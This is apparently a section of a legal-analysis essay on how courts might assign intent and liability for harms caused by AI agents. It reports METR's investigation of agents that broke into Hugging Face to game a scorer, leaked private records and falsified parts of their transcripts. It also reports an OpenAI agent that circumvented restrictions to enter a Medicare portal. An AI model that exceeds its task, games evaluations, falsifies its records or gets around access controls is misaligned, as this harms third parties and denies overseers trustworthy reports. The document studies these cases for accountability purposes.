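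The agents may have had different reasons. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help each other, and some agents ran experiments that risked their own chance of passing so that the group could learn. An agent that joined because others asked might have continued even if it already knew how the scorer worked. It would still have intended the intrusion, but as a means of helping the group.

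The damage to Hugging Face, by contrast, looks like a side effect. The agents shared private records from its databases with one another, but the motives METR describes concern the scorer and the group, not a wish to hurt the company. Even as a side effect, the damage would not be innocent, because METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. That is evidence that they knew they were doing wrong, though not that they foresaw each particular harm. The intrusion also fails Quinn's test, because the agents needed to do something to Hugging Face's property.

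METR thinks the impossible tasks contributed to the attack by driving agents to look for ways to cheat. Researchers could test this in a sealed simulation by giving some groups of agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, then comparing how often each kind of group attacks outside targets. The two rates would put limits on the probability that the impossible tasks were necessary for the attack. But about 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI says it has since deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers, and METR could not query it. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but investigators need a supervised way to rerun it.

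Without reruns, METR had to rely on records. It had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which it estimates cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. The order would matter in court if two agents had tried to do the same damage and the court had to decide whose attempt succeeded.

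The agents had also learned to falsify parts of their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, at least one recorded action differed from what the agent actually did. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Investigators should therefore compare an agent's transcript with records the agent could not alter, such as the victim's server logs.

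The investigation was also less independent than a court might want. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says no important removals went unexplained. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It did not verify OpenAI's own report on the incident. The Decoder reported that METR wants fuller investigations to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

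### Written reasoning as evidence of intent

Much of METR's evidence about the agents' aims comes from their *chains of thought*, the text that a model writes while working out what to do. The agents wrote openly about cheating and about faking their transcripts, and these admissions are more convincing than denials would have been. The agents also seem not to have tried to falsify their reasoning, though they were very interested in falsifying the record of their actions.

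METR isn't sure why. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may not have learned to worry about anyone reading them. But at least one agent asked itself whether "our thoughts" were "necessarily logged". An agent that expected investigators to read its reasoning could leave out its real aim or write down a more acceptable one.

A model's chain of thought may be honest and still leave out something that affected its choice, so the absence of a harmful aim is weak evidence that the model had none. Chains of thought are better evidence of what an agent knew. If an agent writes that a target is out of scope and attacks it anyway, it can hardly have overlooked the restriction. Written reasons are also more convincing if they correctly predict behaviour. An agent that claims to want only information about the scorer should stop attacking once it has that information,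 and investigators can check whether it does.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so METR delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The AI readers made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved it.

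METR did not catch its AI readers lying but is not confident that it would have noticed if they had. A court should therefore use their summaries to find the important passages, and have people read those passages in full. The defence would need the same access. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty passages of the original reasoning, so many in the public report are paraphrases. Paraphrases are a poor basis for judging intent, because a few words can distinguish aiming at a harm from merely expecting it.

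## How jurors judge side effects and machines

Researchers designed these causal definitions to match legal standards, but in many trials jurors apply those standards. If jurors understand "cause" and "intent" differently from the definitions, an investigator's calculation may predict their verdict poorly.

### The chairman who did not care

The best-known experiment on how people judge side effects is in the philosopher Joshua Knobe's *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment.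 In the second story, the programme *helps* the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about helping it.

Of those who read the first story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with nearly 8,000 people in *Many Labs 2*, a replication project. Participants rated their agreement that the chairman acted intentionally on a seven-point scale, and the averages were about 5.3 for harm and 2.2 for help.

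There are several explanations for this "Knobe effect". Knobe argues that moral judgement is part of how people decide whether an act was intentional. Others think people are biased by a desire to blame the chairman, and exaggerate his intent to justify it. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people avoid saying "not intentionally" because it sounds like an excuse. Edouard Machery argued that people see the harm as a downside the chairman accepted in return for profit, whereas the help involved no such trade-off. In one of Machery's stories, a customer who doesn't care about the price pays an extra dollar for a drink. Most people said he paid the extra dollar intentionally, although there is nothing immoral about paying it.

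The formal definitions in this literature treat the chairman's two stories alike. Suppose he values profit at 100 and the environment at 0. Guaranteeing the profit would remove his reason for starting the programme, but guaranteeing the harm or the help would not, so he directly intends neither. In each story he foresees the side effect as certain, so under Ashton's tests he obliquely intends it. If moral value plays no part in intent, no choice of threshold can give the majority's answer that he brought about the harm intentionally but not the help.

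This is less of a problem in court than it first seems, because prosecutions concern harmful side effects, not helpful ones. In the harm story, the *Woollin* direction would also allow the majority's answer, because the chairman was sure of the harm. But if jurors are more willing to call a side effect intentional when it is worse, then in cases where the harm was not certain, they may convict a reckless killer of murder because the result was so terrible. Legal training may not solve this. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, found that even professional judges were more likely to call a side effect intentional when it was worse.

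Other experiments have tested the legal categories directly. Shen and colleagues found that people could reliably tell purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct apart, but could not reliably tell knowing conduct from reckless conduct. Ashton's threshold C is supposed to mark the boundary between those last two, so moving C from 0.95 to 0.99 might make little difference to real verdicts. Ginther and colleagues found that people could largely apply the Model Penal Code's levels of culpability to circumstances, such as whether a briefcase contains drugs, but that people often thought recklessness was enough for punishment where the law usually requires knowledge.

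### The same crime by a person and a machine

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments in which British and American participants read that an AI system had robbed a bank by hacking hundreds of accounts after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

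In the first experiment, 50 people judged a case in which Brown asked the AI only to make money, and it chose to hack the bank. They rated the AI 80 for causing the loss and Brown 42. The second experiment, with about 160 people, added a version in which Brown ordered the hack and one in which the AI chose both the goal and the method. Participants held Brown more responsible when he ordered the hack, and the AI more responsible when it chose the method. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference.

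The third experiment, with 160 people, swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Combining it with the second lets us compare a human and an AI that did the same thing:

| What the party did | Human: cause | AI: cause | Human: blame | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 82 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out an order to hack | 84 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
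| Asked only for money | 51 | 27 | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack when asked for money | 93 | 80 | 94 | 74 |

The human scored higher on both measures in every row. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous, so an AI that obeys an order seems to have had less choice than a person who obeys one. The comparison is imperfect because they recruited the two groups separately and every version concerns the same crime.

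The ratings also differ from the but-for test. When Brown ordered the hack, participants thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely without him or without the AI, yet they rated him as much more of a cause than the AI. The difference was clearer in the fourth experiment, which added a developer who knew that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway. Participants put the chance of the loss without Brown at 59 out of 100, perhaps because they assumed someone else would have misused the AI. They still gave him 86 for causing it, the highest of the three parties.

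The developer scored 78 for cause in that version. In another version, Brown asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised, and the developer had failed to do adequate safety tests. There the developer scored 82, the AI 73 and Brown 38. Adding the developer lowered Brown's blame from 50 in the second experiment to 36, but did not significantly change the AI's. The developer was clearly at fault in both versions, so we cannot tell how people would judge a developer that had tested its system carefully.

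A change in the description alone could also help Brown. In the fifth experiment, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his blame fell to 28, although his actions were the same. His lawyer would have good reason to describe the AI in as many parts as possible. This resembles the problem of choosing variables in a causal model, except that jurors may not notice that anyone has made a choice.

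### Why other experiments disagree

Experiments on driving often find that people judge machines more harshly than humans. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers across different situations, and blamed mistakes in simple situations more than those in new or complex ones. In an experiment with 2,647 people, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, found the same bias against machines when the details of an accident were unspecified. Participants' blame also depended heavily on how hard they thought the driver had tried to prevent the accident. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, report that people assign responsibility even to AI systems that only advise a human.

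These results need not contradict the bank experiments, because a crash is usually an accident, while hacking a bank is deliberate. In a review of the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Franklin notes that people blame machines more for physical harm and humans more for unfairness. Franklin also cites work by Ashton and others, who found that people ascribe intent to AI much as they do to humans. If so, the Knobe effect may extend to machines.

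Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado tried to reconcile such mixed findings in *Causal Framework of Artificial Autonomous Agent Responsibility* (2022). Their framework models what leads people to assign responsibility, rather than what caused the accident. It describes the effects of nine factors: causality, role, knowledge, objective foreseeability, capability, intent, desire, autonomy and character. Two experiments on machines can therefore produce different results because they differ in, say, the machine's role or apparent capability.

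Like the law, the framework separates desire from intent, but it also includes character, which is not in any of the Code's definitions of fault. It was a proposal with some initial findings, and its creators suggested testing it with a game that generates many different scenarios. Carro and Lagnado later based their scheme for classifying participants' explanations on the framework. In their first experiment, 26% of explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy, 18% broken norms and 6% capability.

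### Where the machine's fault goes

Because an AI system cannot be a defendant, a jury that blames one has to assign that fault to someone else or ignore it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 199 American mock jurors, each of whom judged two of four accidental harms. The scenarios involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it.

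About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one scenario. Jurors blamed it more often when the company had also contributed to the harm. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting data and the company none, reasoning that the company was not directly involved. Another gave the AI 35% but observed that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Jurors who thought the AI systems they used every day had minds were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the scenarios.

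Three jurors began with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript but reacted differently when they could no longer blame the AI:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One increased every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

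The third juror reduced the company's share of the fault even though there was more fault to assign. If a court cuts damages by the victim's share of the fault, the reduction costs a victim who lost $100,000 another $15,000.

Nguyen and colleagues call such shifts "blame leakage". Jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 answers. In 73% of these, the victim, the user or both ended up with more fault than if the company had taken over the AI's share. The figure is 27% if we count only increases larger than a proportional split of the AI's share would produce. The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI changes how jurors compare the remaining parties, but it may include some jurors who just changed their minds, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

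### Copying, correcting or guiding jurors

These experiments raise the question of whether a formal definition should reproduce jurors' judgements, correct them or help jurors to reach them.

There is a democratic case for copying jurors' judgements. Lord Bridge left intention to the jury's good sense in *Moloney*, and an ordinary word in a statute arguably means what ordinary people mean by it. Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley have argued that if criminal law departs too far from the community's sense of justice, it loses moral credibility and people become less willing to obey it. A company that wants to predict a verdict also needs a model of what jurors will do. But it is unclear which judgement to copy. Brown's blame was 50 when the story described one AI system and 28 when it described two components, and there is no more reason to treat one number as the community's view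 than the other.

Someone who wants to correct jurors can reply that like cases should be treated alike. Developers cannot follow a standard that changes with how a lawyer describes their product, and a victim should not lose money because the software that harmed them cannot be sued. The philosopher Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility. Where a legislature has defined intent, jurors have a duty to apply that definition instead of their own.

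Correction could, however, discard a sound judgement about blame. The chairman's remark shows his indifference to a serious harm, and on the view that Antill describes, such indifference is what makes people blameworthy. People who call the harm intentional may be right about how much blame the chairman deserves, and may be using "intentionally" because the question offered no other word. A formal definition of intent can exclude this judgement and leave it to be considered under recklessness or at sentencing.

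That is a good reason to use the definitions to structure the jury's questions. A judge could ask whether the chairman would still have started the programme if it had left the environment unharmed, and then whether he knew that it would cause harm. If the jurors answer yes to both, the harm is a foreseen side effect, and they do not have to decide what "intentionally" means. English judges already give many juries a "route to verdict", a written series of questions leading to a decision.

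Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors whether each party caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When the answers implied that one party was more at fault than another, jurors gave that party at least as much of the fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the same shares were assigned at random. But when the answers were identical for two parties, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% at random. The questions therefore seem useful for deciding who was more at fault, but not for setting percentages.

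They would also have to cover the AI's conduct. The mock jurors learned that the AI could not bear fault, but nobody told them who should answer for what it did. A judge who explained this before jurors divided the fault might prevent some of the leakage.

Structured questions cannot stop jurors from choosing a result first and then answering the questions to fit it. In the last part of the experiment, some jurors learned of rules under which a small change in the share of fault could greatly change what the victim received. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, but one juror lowered the victim's share of fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. If jurors must record an answer to each question, as some American civil juries do, an appeal court can at least see which answer decided the case.

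## Tracing fault from the system to people and companies

When mock jurors learned that an AI system could not bear fault, some shifted its share to the company that deployed it and others to the victim. Courts have more settled ways of handling harm done through something that can't be sued or prosecuted, but the blame can still fall on the wrong party. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Operational Agency*, by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, recounts that prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and instead charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Accident investigators had found that the driver was distracted, but the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish warns that people in this position can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

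### Four routes from the harm to a person or company

Suppose a murderer tricks a nurse into injecting a patient with poison. Because the nurse is innocent, the law treats the injection as the murderer's own act, under the doctrine of *innocent agency*. Section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code applies this doctrine to anyone who causes an innocent person to do the prohibited act while having the mental state that the crime requires. Using software as an instrument leads to the same result, even though software is not a person. In a causal graph, the doctrine relies on the arrow from the person's instruction to the system's action, and on what that person intended or knew. A bank manager who tells a trading agent to spoof the market is guilty of spoofing, but a manager who only wants the agent to make money is not, even if it learns to spoof on its own.

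*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It relies on the employer's control over the employee, but the employee must also have committed a wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong. Mukherjee and Chang add that an AI agent cannot be a company's agent in the legal sense either, because that relationship requires both sides to consent. A company is still liable when a human employee carelessly gives an AI agent access to a database.

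Roman law had a similar problem with slaves, who had no legal personality but could trade with a fund provided by their master. If the master had ordered a deal, he owed the whole debt. If the slave had made the deal while managing the fund, the master owed at most what the fund was worth. A modern version could make companies fully liable for what they tell their AI agents to do, and liable up to a limit for whatever else the agents do. But the Roman rule concerned trade, where a limit may be fair because a merchant can refuse to deal with a slave. It may not be fair to a pedestrian, who never agreed to deal with a robot.

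A company can also be at fault, although its knowledge is usually scattered among many people. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an American appeal court allowed jurors to add together what different employees knew. Under this doctrine of *collective knowledge*, if one engineer knows that an agent erases old files when storage runs low, and another knows that the only backups are among the old files, the company knows both facts. Applying the doctrine depends on which arrows in the causal graph carry information to the company's staff, and on when that information arrived. The doctrine seems less useful for proving purpose, because combining facts that employees knew innocently does not show that the company had an aim.

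*Product liability* can be established without proving anyone's mental state. The usual American test is whether a safer design was practical, so the relevant arrow in the causal graph runs from the developer's design choice to the system's behaviour. However, American courts have often refused to treat software as a product, reasoning that it supplies only information or ideas, so victims have had to prove negligence.

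| Doctrine | What it relies on | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent agency | a person's instruction to the system, and that person's mental state | nobody had the mental state the crime requires |
| Vicarious liability | the employer's control over an employee who did wrong | only the AI system misbehaved |
| Collective knowledge | information that reached the company's staff before the harm | the information arrived too late, or the crime requires purpose |
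| Product defect | the developer's design choice | no safer design was practical, or the court says software is not a product |

### The Operational Agency Graph

Mukherjee and Chang argue that AI weakens these doctrines because the system makes its own decisions between a human choice and the harm. Their Operational Agency Graph is meant to let a court trace fault through the system to the people behind it. Its nodes are individual people, legal entities such as companies and public bodies, and AI agents. A court judges people by their own actions, knowledge and care, and companies by their policies, risk management and collective knowledge. AI agents cannot be liable, so the court examines three characteristics that stand in for the usual elements of fault.

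| Characteristic of the AI agent | Stands in for | Where to find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | intent | the reward function and training data |
| Predictive processing | foresight | risk scores and logged warnings |
| Safety architecture | care | filters, approval steps and records of testing |

Each edge between nodes has a direction, a type and a weight. The type briefly describes the interaction, for example as a "control prompt". The weight is a judgement of how much the interaction matters to liability, such as light, moderate or heavy. It increases if the interaction gave the system a legally problematic goal, if the harm was foreseeable, or if someone failed to take reasonable care.

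In the main example, a user asks an AI agent called CreatorBot for a report on trends in renewable energy. CreatorBot launches other agents, called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang suppose that a lawsuit uncovers evidence that the developer had rewarded CreatorBot for collecting data quickly and treated legal compliance as secondary. The developer's testers had reported that CreatorBot identified illegal copying as the most efficient method, and CreatorBot had logged warnings before going ahead. The main safeguard was a list of known pirate sites, although a filter that recognised copyright notices was feasible. The edge from the developer to CreatorBot in the causal graph is therefore heavy.

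The edge from the user to CreatorBot is light, because the user asked for something lawful and could not see what the ScraperBots were doing. In a second version, the user's edge is heavy too, because the user knows how aggressively CreatorBot collects data and tells it to bypass the access restrictions on a competitor's research portal. The edge from CreatorBot to the ScraperBots adds no fault of its own in either version. Mukherjee and Chang argue that CreatorBot does not break the chain of causation by launching the ScraperBots, because that is the very risk the developer created.

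The graph also applies to real cases, such as an October 2023 accident involving a driverless taxi run by Cruise. A human driver in another car hit a pedestrian, who landed in the taxi's path. The taxi also hit the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the impact as a side-on collision. Instead of staying still, the taxi pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. The edge from Cruise to its software is heavy, partly because two competitors, Waymo and Mobileye, have publicly documented designs that bring a vehicle to a safe stop.

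Part of this analysis relies on hindsight. Mukherjee and Chang call Cruise's constructive knowledge "undeniable" because its own investigation and its recall of 950 vehicles confirmed the fault. Both came after the accident, so they do not show what Cruise should have known beforehand. Mukherjee and Chang also argue, more convincingly, that anyone designing such a taxi should have realised that a person might be under it after a serious collision.

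### What the edge weights leave out

*Operational Agency* describes its graph as a map of causation, but acknowledges in a footnote that the framework does not address causation in fact, meaning whether the harm would have happened anyway. The graph has no equations for calculating this.

In the Cruise case, for example, the analysis centres on Cruise and its software and gives no weight to the driver who hit the pedestrian first. With a structural causal model, we could hold both collisions fixed and intervene to keep the taxi still. The pedestrian would then have only the injuries from the collisions, so the decision to pull over caused only the injuries from the dragging. A court would need to know this when calculating damages.

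The second version of the CreatorBot example has a similar problem. Let J equal 1 if the user sends the malicious prompt, F equal 1 if the developer installs the better filter, and U equal 1 if the prompt would get past that filter. H equals 1 if the ScraperBots copy the competitor's portal:

H = J and (not F or U)

The user sent the prompt and the developer had not installed the better filter, so J = 1, F = 0 and H = 1. If we set J to 0, the portal is safe, so the prompt was a but-for cause. If we set F to 1, the portal is safe only if U = 0. Suppose engineers install the better filter, send the same prompt 100 times, and find that it gets through 90 times. The probability that the missing filter was a but-for cause is then about 0.1, so a civil claim based on it should fail. If the prompt gets through 30 times, the probability is about 0.7 and the claim could succeed. The developer's edge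 would have a large weight in both cases.

Another difficulty is that Mukherjee and Chang let a single edge run in both directions, to represent two parties who keep influencing each other. A structural causal model has no loops, so each message between a user and an agent would need its own variable. Without separate variables, we could not change the user's third message and calculate what the agent would have done next.

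The weights also depend heavily on who assigns them. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that one internal email about a risk might justify a moderate weight, and that a pattern of warnings ignored for commercial reasons would justify a heavy one. They leave the cases in between to the court, and they give no rule for dividing damages between two heavy edges. In the second CreatorBot example, they say the user's prompt could be a *superseding cause*, which would normally relieve the developer, but that the developer might still be liable.

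An AI agent's characteristics can also be misleading evidence of human fault. Mukherjee and Chang treat an agent's goals as the encoded will of its creators. That may be true of a reward function, but a trained system can end up pursuing a different goal, as when the CoinRun program headed for the end of the level instead of the coin. Logged warnings that nobody at the company read can support a finding of negligence but not, by themselves, one of recklessness.

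The graph's main advantage is that a court can use it without being able to rerun the system. Lawyers can use it to work out which documents to request and from whom, and to avoid focusing on whoever was nearest to the harm. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler checklist. Its test for negligence is whether each party caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. This restores causation to the inquiry but gives no method for establishing it. A court could instead use a structural causal model to find which choices caused the harm, and then the Operational Agency Graph to organise the evidence about how blameworthy each one was.

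### Statutes and rulings

The European Union has made causation easier to prove in some cases. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data they do not use for work, without having to prove that anyone was careless. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

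The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

The presumptions matter most when the evidence gives only upper and lower limits on the probability of causation. Suppose simulations put the probability that a delivery robot's faulty map was necessary for an accident between 0.4 and 0.9. An injured pedestrian might lose under the ordinary rule because the lower limit is below one half. But if such maps typically lead to collisions, the manufacturer, which has the logs and the software, has to disprove the link.

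A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped claimants who had to prove fault by presuming, in some cases, a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did. That link is often the hardest arrow in the causal graph for an outsider to establish. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so these claims still depend on national law.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out one version of the argument that a machine's choice breaks the chain of causation. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer can argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do, which may often matter more than the argument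 the law bars.

The Law Commission of England and Wales published a discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, in July 2025. The paper warned that the autonomy and opacity of AI systems could make causation and mental elements hard to prove, leaving gaps where nobody is liable. It did not propose any reforms.

American courts have started to decide which parts of an AI system can support a claim. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida declined to accept this argument at that stage and allowed the product liability claim to continue. Mukherjee and Chang emphasise that the court distinguished what the chatbot said from how the company had designed it, including its lack of age checks. The ruling did not decide whether the design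 caused the death, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's hiring software discriminated against them by race, age and disability. Workday argued that the law did not cover it because it only supplied the software. In 2024 the court let the claims continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, making the company their agent. This theory avoids the problem that software cannot legally be anyone's agent. In May 2025 the court preliminarily let applicants pursue the age claim collectively.

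Other cases involve shared fault. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached for his dropped phone when his car killed a young woman. In August 2025 a Miami jury gave the driver 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it turned to the portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. It got the server to carry out its instructions without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence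 that the agent saw patients' records.

The agent's actions caused the intrusion, but so did OpenAI's decision to run the test on the open internet and the flaw in the portal. If any one of these had been absent, the agent would not have got into the portal as it did. It is harder to say whether the lack of the usual safeguards was a cause because, as with CreatorBot's filter, it was a but-for cause only if those safeguards would have stopped the agent. OpenAI could investigate this by repeating the task many times on a sealed copy of the portal, with and without the safeguards.

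ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". That can be true even if the agent intended the intrusion. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent could not get some of the information it requested and then circumvented the restrictions. If it had been certain to get that information anyway, it would apparently have had no reason to break in. The intrusion therefore looks like a means rather than a side effect, although this is only an inference from the reported order of events.

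The agent's intent does not automatically become OpenAI's. Innocent agency would require someone at the company to have had the necessary mental state, and none of the published evidence suggests that anyone did. Vicarious liability would require an employee to have committed a wrong, such as setting up the test carelessly.

OpenAI's knowledge has to be judged as of June, when it ran the Medicare test. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, so it is not evidence of what OpenAI knew then. Earlier logs would be evidence, especially if they showed other agents getting around access controls. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, but that is relevant only to what the company did next.

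OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips on 10 September, at least 29 days after documenting the intrusion. Services Australia noticed the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. ITPro reported that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The delay could not have caused the June intrusion, but it gave other hackers more time to find the same flaw. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to report such incidents. Where the law requires disclosure, late or false reporting can be a separate wrong. Cruise's $500,000 criminal penalty, for instance, was for submitting a false report to federal investigators, not for injuring the pedestrian.

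Negligence seems the most promising basis for blaming OpenAI for the intrusion. Anyone who gives an agent a research task, internet access and fewer safeguards than usual should foresee that it might try to get around a refusal. OpenAI could have used copies of the websites, although this might have made the test less realistic. But a negligence claim also requires damage, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor. Even if the EU's product liability rules applied in Australia, they would be a poor fit for an internal model that is not known to have injured anyone. In a Californian civil case, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the claimant would still have to prove the rest of the claim.

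Criminal liability is also difficult to establish. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and the deputy prime minister said the incident raised questions about whether anyone had broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they had not determined whether one occurred. Part of the difficulty is that intrusion offences tend to require intent. The main American statute, for example, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", and software cannot be the defendant.

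In November 2026 the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit the offence if a model it had developed "engages in harmful conduct" and the company had not taken reasonable precautions against this. Under that wording, prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions instead of proving that someone there intended the harm. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the proposed laws would have covered the June incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

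Britain has offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud, but these depend on a crime by someone associated with the company. An AI agent cannot commit a crime, so Australia would have to define "harmful conduct" without relying on one. A definition that included all unauthorised access would cover an agent that followed a mislabelled link into a private system. If the definition included only access the agent was trying to gain, prosecutors would need a definition of intent that applies to software.

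## Whether an artificial agent can itself be responsible

Even if legislators agreed on a definition of intent that applies to software, and investigators used it to show that an AI agent broke into a private system on purpose, this would not establish that the agent was responsible for the intrusion. The formal definitions cover what a system did, what it expected and why it acted, but not whether it is conscious or deserves blame. Very simple machines can satisfy conditions like Ashton's requirement of foresight and an aim, or Beckers's assumption that an AI system controls its actions whenever its program runs correctly.

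### A thermostat with a utility function

Suppose a thermostat's utility function assigns 10 to a warm room and subtracts 1 for heating. Heating a cold room is then worth 10 − 1 = 9. If the room were certain to be warm anyway, leaving the heating off would be worth 10, so the thermostat would leave it off. By the guarantee calculation, it therefore intends to warm the room. If its model also includes a cracked boiler that is certain to fill the house with deadly carbon monoxide when the heating is on, but its utility function gives no weight to the people inside, it will still turn the heating on. Under Ashton's tests it then obliquely intends their deaths, as the plane owner did.

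Calling the thermostat a murderer would be absurd. One way to avoid this is to apply the definitions only to agents and define agents more strictly. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. They add a second layer to the causal graph, with variables for the mechanisms behind the ordinary ones, including the system's decision rule. We can then intervene on how an action affects the world and see whether the decision rule changes in response.

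Suppose we rewire a house so that turning the heating on cools the room. An ordinary thermostat, which just turns the heating on below a set temperature, will keep doing so and make the room colder and colder. It responds to the temperature but not to the effects of its own actions, so it is not an agent. This test improves on the behavioural test of intent, which the ordinary thermostat passes. The thermostat with a utility function would recalculate and leave the heating off if its model included the new wiring, so it still counts as an agent.

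The answer also depends on how much of a system's history we include. If engineers would have noticed the strange wiring and designed a different thermostat, then the system made up of the thermostat and its engineers adapts. The CoinRun program that ignored the coin had a fixed policy after training, but training it again in a changed game could produce a different policy, so whether it is an agent depends on whether we count the training as part of the system. This matters less for agents built on language models, which often change their plans when an action has an unexpected result.

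Adaptation is a useful minimum requirement for agency, but it is not enough for responsibility. A dog that scratches at a door to get out will try barking if scratching stops working, but we don't hold dogs legally responsible for what they do. Chiappetta and Mahari's scores for intentional behaviour could provide a higher threshold, but they designed the scores to show how much supervision a system needs, not whether it deserves blame.

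### Three conditions for responsibility

The usual argument against machine responsibility is:

1. An agent is responsible for a harm only if it controlled its action, could understand the reasons against it, and is a suitable target for blame.
2. Present AI systems lack at least one of these.
3. Therefore, present AI systems are not responsible for harms, even those they caused and intended in the formal sense.

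The second premise needs only one condition to fail, so we can consider them separately.

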